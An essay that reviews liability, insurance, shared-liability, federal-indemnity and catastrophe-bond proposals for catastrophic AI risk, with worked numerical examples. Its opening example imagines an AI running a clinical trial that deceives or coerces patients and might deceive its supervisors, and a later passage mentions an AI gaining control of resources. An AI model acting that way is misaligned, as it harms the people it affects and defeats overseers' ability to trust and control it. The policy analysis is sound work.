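In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, addresses the problem that nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters. He proposes strict liability for AI systems that developers can't reliably predict or control, which courts could impose by treating such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. When a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, he would add punitive damages on top of compensation.

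Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The accident is small, but a system willing to deceive its supervisors might have done something much worse. Each plaintiff's punitive damages would be:

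S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the expected compensation for everyone the system harms. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of EP across all the injuries.

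Suppose the system had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, about what COVID-19 is estimated to have cost the United States. N, the expected harm from that disaster, is then $160 million. The system also injures patients and makes billing errors that have little to do with the catastrophic risk.

| Plaintiffs | Compensation | Link to the catastrophe (EP) | Calculation | Punitive damages |
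|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced patients | $30m | 1 | 160 × 30/40 × 1/0.8 | $150m |
| Customers with wrong bills | $10m | 0.2 | 160 × 10/40 × 0.2/0.8 | $10m |
| All | $40m | 0.8 (average) | | $160m |

The developer pays $200 million for an accident that did $40 million of harm. Fixing the billing errors beforehand would have saved it $10 million in compensation, but the patients would still have received the full $160 million in punitive damages. The developer could have lowered the punitive damages only by reducing the risk of catastrophe.

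The formula can set punitive damages too low, because nobody can sue until a near miss happens. If the chance of one was only 10 percent, the developer expected to pay $16 million in punitive damages for creating $160 million of expected harm. Awarding ten times as much would correct this, and the formula does so if CT is the harm expected in advance ($4 million here). But Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which removes the correction. For rarer near misses, the corrected award would bankrupt most developers. At a 0.1 percent chance, it would be $160 billion.

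A developer might also prevent the small accidents and leave the catastrophic risk in place. The weights in the formula discourage this only if at least one small accident still happens. In a reply to readers, Weil agrees that his framework wouldn't work very well if developers expect few warning shots.

American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely way to change this. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, warns that basing awards on hypothetical disasters might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also expects juries' estimates of the risk to vary so much that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. Weil answers, in a commentary for LawAI, that every program for reducing AI risk depends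 on some estimate of the risk. That is true, but a regulator can often choose a sensible rule from a rough estimate, whereas a jury has to set a sum, and an estimate that is ten times too high makes the award ten times too high.

### Insurers in place of auditors

Weil would also make insurance compulsory. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own auditors. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies that competed for banks' business before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money if it is too lenient. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories when it began in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment.

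Policies would last a year and cover everything the developer does. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a major training run, released a model's weights or found unexpected capabilities. It would charge more when it couldn't evaluate a model, so developers could lower their premiums by letting outsiders test their systems.

The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil says officials wouldn't need to judge which models are safe, but his original proposal ties the required cover to a model's dangerous capabilities, which somebody would have to measure first. If officials can't, they will have to trust figures from companies that want a low requirement.

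Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, raises a different objection to strict liability in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026). He argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. To overcome this objection, Weil's plan would have to improve safety, since higher payments to victims wouldn't be enough.

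Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the largest dangers. He also expects precautions against ordinary losses to reduce catastrophic risk, because the security and containment failures behind the Hugging Face attack could also cause a much worse event. This is plausible for containment, but less so for a danger that appears only in more capable models and has never led to a claim.

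### One liable company and a cap

Trout's 2024 proposal, based on nuclear law, would make the developer alone strictly liable, up to a cap, for "critical AI occurrences," meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would also have to carry insurance.

As with reactors, making one company liable stretches the supply of insurance further, but deployers then owe nothing. Trout expects deployers to have less control as models become more autonomous. But the freight company in the port case still decided what its agent could access, and under this scheme it would not be liable for a resulting catastrophe. The developer would have to make its customers careful by restricting what they can do or cutting off the reckless ones.

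As with the nuclear ceiling, Trout thinks a cap well above a developer's assets does little to reduce care. He suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make developers scale back their activities but wouldn't make them more careful. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. For a developer with $20 billion to lose, the precaution reduces expected losses by $20 million a year, with or without a $200 billion cap. For a developer with $400 billion to lose, it reduces them by $400 million without the cap but only $200 million with it. If the precaution costs $300 million a year, the richer developer would save money by taking it only if there were no cap.

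Trout's claim therefore holds for start-ups but not for the largest companies. In his 2025 article, he puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic now has about $237 billion in cash and short-term investments. A cap set at several times each developer's wealth would fit his argument better than a single cap for all developers.

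Insurance wouldn't cover all the liability below the cap either. If the developer with $20 billion also had $20 billion of insurance, about the practical maximum, it could still pay only $40 billion of the $200 billion it might owe.

Trout also assumes that safety spending barely responds to losses this large. That may be right for testing, since a developer can run out of useful tests. It seems wrong for delay, because each extra week before a release costs revenue and may reduce the risk a little more. Trout might classify a delay as less activity rather than as safety spending, but it still protects the public.

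### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Trout used to think developers took too little care mainly because they couldn't pay for a catastrophe. By 2025, he put more weight on their race for customers and their overconfidence. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave very differently if each company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

His new mandate would apply only to the few most advanced developers and to specific catastrophic risks. Each policy would have to cover at least about $2 billion, and it couldn't exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating. Developers couldn't use captives (insurers they own themselves), because these would share their optimism and their interest in winning the race.

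Trout contrasts this with a law that requires many companies to buy $100 million policies covering all sorts of AI harm. Insurers would compete for that business and wait for claims to learn what to charge. They would also spread their attention over many customers. Insurance insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100 million.

However, insurers probably wouldn't sell the cover Trout wants. From his conversations with them, he expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and the supply to run out well before $2 billion. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government would force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that has to offer the cover. He prefers the mutual because it would return surplus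 premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers.

Under negligence law, a single insurer for the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping ordinary practice undemanding, because courts often judge a company's care by what its competitors do. The insurer would still have reason to bring the worst developer up to the usual standard, but less reason to raise that standard. Trout prefers strict liability partly for this reason. In the United States, where negligence is the default, his proposed mandate would probably need a change in liability law to work as he intends.

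Trout accepts that insurers may be able to base premiums only on obvious things, such as how large a developer is and where customers use its models. Such premiums would affect how much developers do more than how carefully they do it. He expects insurers to influence care by setting conditions for coverage, such as requiring defenses against malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI system reads. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price rare risks fairly well once they have identified them, but insurers did not anticipate the 2001 terrorist attacks or the COVID-19 shutdowns. He would therefore require the AI insurer to search for new threats.

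The cover is also small for the richest developers. At a premium rate of 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. That price is unlikely to slow a race. The mutual's power would come mainly from its ability to refuse cover to a developer that needs it to operate legally. As in any compulsory pool, competing members could abuse that power, and they might also agree to be lenient with one another.

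### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe when the responsible company can't pay for it. Friedman bases the proposal on state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would rise with its estimated riskiness. Friedman hopes this would lead companies to inspect one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems.

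In the strictest version, the other developers pay only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has. This leaves its own incentive to take care unchanged. A developer with $100 billion still loses $100 billion in a $500 billion disaster, just as it would without the scheme. Any improvement in its behavior has to come from pressure by the other developers.

Suppose four equally risky rivals would each owe $100 billion for the rest of that disaster. An inspection program that cuts the disaster's yearly chance from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent would save each rival an expected $100 million a year. If the program costs $150 million, no rival will pay for it alone. All four would gain by paying $37.5 million each, but each would gain more by letting the other three pay. Rivals would therefore probably need a joint inspection body with compulsory fees, like the one nuclear operators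 created. Friedman's best comparison is with large American law firms, which compete for clients but have formed mutuals to insure one another. Those firms chose their partners, whereas a frontier developer would have to share losses with every company the law included.

The formula for dividing the cost could also fail to reward care. Friedman suggests basing each developer's share on its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, which mostly measure how much a developer does. A company that doubled its testing would owe the same share as before, while one that carelessly trained a smaller model would owe less. To account for care, the formula would need to include audit results or something similar.

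Friedman also considers making rivals pay before the responsible company is bankrupt, in case its collapse would interrupt valuable safety research or let a less careful company buy its assets. If rivals started paying after the first $50 billion, the developer in the example would have only half as much to lose. He would treat the rivals' payments as a loan that the developer repays over time, which preserves its incentive if it survives and earns enough. The rivals may not have the money either, because a disaster large enough to ruin one AI company could also destroy much of the others' value.

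Competition law allows some of the cooperation this plan needs. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive the rule of reason, under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Sharing a method for testing models should be fairly easy to defend. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, because competitors that jointly hold back products usually raise prices. An article in Lawfare warns that even the possibility of enforcement can stop cautious companies from cooperating, and suggests an exemption like the one for sharing cybersecurity information.

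The government's position is also unclear. The federal agencies that enforce competition law have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, they asked in February 2026 whether to issue new ones. Friedman proposes that the law creating the shared liability include an exemption from competition law. The exemption would have to let developers inspect one another without letting them divide the market or shut out a competitor.

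### A government promise with a price

Some disasters would cause losses greater than the assets of the whole industry. Trout proposes a compulsory federal indemnity for these. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power, and the government would take on its liability for disasters that private insurers can't cover. A federal agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do, and experts would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey. If the experts thought a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1.6 billion.

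The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts answer a question and predict how the others will answer. They earn more if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40 percent say the risk is above 1 in 10,000 but the average prediction was 20 percent, those experts gain. The other 60 percent, who said the risk is not above that level, lose because the group expected 80 percent to give that answer.

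The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who sees a high risk will expect that view to be more common than the group realizes, so an honest answer offers the best chance of a bonus. The method works only if experts believe most of the others are also honest.

Developers would take part in the survey, although they want low fees. Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber them, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. He would also consider ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The developer would then have no reason to play down its own risk, but it might exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees.

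Honest experts can still misjudge the risk. If the true risk was 1 in 1,000, the fee should have been $16 billion, and developers charged too little would train too many dangerous models. If it was 1 in 100,000, the fee should have been $160 million, and charging too much might stop a useful model. The scoring method can't detect a mistake that nearly all the experts share, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

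The fee also has to fall when a developer becomes safer, because the indemnity removes the developer's other financial reason to avoid paying damages. Trout criticizes the government's old nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on a reactor's power output and so rewarded only building smaller reactors. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it, but a fee based on that alone would have the same fault. To reward testing, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, and the experts would need enough access to judge them.

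Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research that developers choose together. Under a method called quadratic financing, the government adds more money when more companies contribute. It would add nothing to a project that received $4 million from one developer, but would add $12 million if four developers gave $1 million each. Developers could cheat by disguising one contribution as several, so the government would have to check who was paying.

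A free government guarantee is simpler than a risk-based fee, but it gives developers less reason to be careful. Suppose better safeguards halve the 1 in 10,000 risk. A fee that tracked the risk perfectly would fall by $800 million per training run. If the experts put every risk at a tenth of its true level, the fee would still fall by $80 million. Under a free guarantee, the developer would save nothing on the covered loss. A rough fee is better for safety than no fee, as long as it responds to what the developer does.

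Developers may already expect a free bailout because, Trout argues, the government can't convincingly promise to let a vital industry fail or leave disaster victims without help. Weil suggests a backstop like the federal program for terrorism insurance, in which the government shares the cost of extreme attacks and total payouts stop at $100 billion a year. Such a program would help victims of an AI catastrophe, but its effect on how carefully developers manage risk would depend on what it charged them and whether the charge varied with their risk.

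Unlike damages, Trout's fee could discourage developers from risking human extinction, because they pay it before training begins. For that type of disaster, the fee works as a tax on risk, and the indemnity that comes with it is worthless.

### Investors who bet against a catastrophe

Insurers often sell part of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose similar bonds for AI. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could benefit from the market they describe.

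Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. If no such catastrophe occurs, they get their money back when the bond ends.

Reti and Weil expect the coupon to be 10 to 14 percent a year. They assume an expected loss of 2 percent of the money invested, and that investors will demand an extra four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain. If better safeguards halved the expected loss on a $100 million bond, the same formula would lower the annual coupon from $10–14 million to $5–7 million. The developer would save at least $5 million a year by removing $1 million of expected losses, but only if investors could see that the risk had fallen.

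Reti and Weil want an independent index of each developer's safety, similar to a credit rating. Developers would publish information about their risks and let outsiders audit them, so investors could compare their test results, security and other controls. Investors still couldn't see a flaw that no test had found, and an index that missed it would lower the coupon on a dangerous company's bond.

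The contract also has to define a catastrophe, and each possible trigger has a weakness:

| What releases the money | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court award against the developer | Closely matches what it owes | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a set amount of resources | Fast | May occur without much damage, or not occur in a real disaster |
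| AI losses across the industry above a set level | No need to decide which company was responsible | The developer's own care has little effect on the trigger |

Reti and Weil suggest having a measurable event set the money aside and a court decide whether to release it. One reader of their essay asked how the contract would treat an AI system that controlled money through an account in a person's name, or several developers' systems working together. Another objected that no courts or measurements would remain after the disasters people fear most.

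The first bonds would be small. Reti and Weil imagine five developers paying about $10 million a year each, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of bonds in total, or at most $100 million per developer. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. But an AI disaster would probably also push down technology shares, so investors could lose money on the bonds and the rest of their portfolios at once, which is rarely a problem with hurricane bonds.

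Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers assumed. It could also mean investors didn't trust the trigger.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What the developer still bears | Who prices the risk | Who monitors | Deployers | Payment to victims | Losses nobody can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages and compulsory insurance | The retention, uninsured losses and any punitive damages it can't insure | Insurers and juries | Insurers | Can also be liable | Compensation and punitive damages, up to assets and cover | Developer pays only if a near miss comes first |
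| Capped, exclusive liability | The retention and uninsured losses below the cap | Insurers | Insurers | Not liable | Up to the cap, if assets and cover reach it | Left to a public scheme |
| Narrow mandate with a mutual | The retention and losses above the limit | The mutual | The mutual | Outside the mandate | About $2 billion or more of cover, plus the developer's assets | Left to a public scheme |
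| Shared residual liability | All it owns, in the strictest version | A formula | Rival developers | Ordinary law | The developer's assets, then its rivals' | Anything above the industry's assets |
| Public indemnity | The fee | Surveyed experts | Experts, if they have access | Not liable | Federal money | Developer pays a fee in advance |
| Catastrophe bonds | The coupon and losses above the bond | Investors and a safety index | Outside auditors | Ordinary law | The bond money, once the trigger is met | Anything above the bond and the developer's assets |

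Victims would receive very different amounts under these designs. Suppose a developer with $100 billion causes a $300 billion disaster. A $100 million bond would raise the total available to $100.1 billion, and a $2 billion insurance policy would raise it to $102 billion. Even a $20 billion policy would bring the total to only 40 percent of the losses. Only the rivals or the government could pay the rest, and without any insurance the rivals would need $200 billion between them to cover it.

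Friedman and Weil think lawmakers could combine several designs. In a combined scheme, a company with $100 billion could easily bear the first $2 billion of any loss before a mutual paid anything. A start-up with $50 million couldn't, so it would need a smaller retention or a separate policy.
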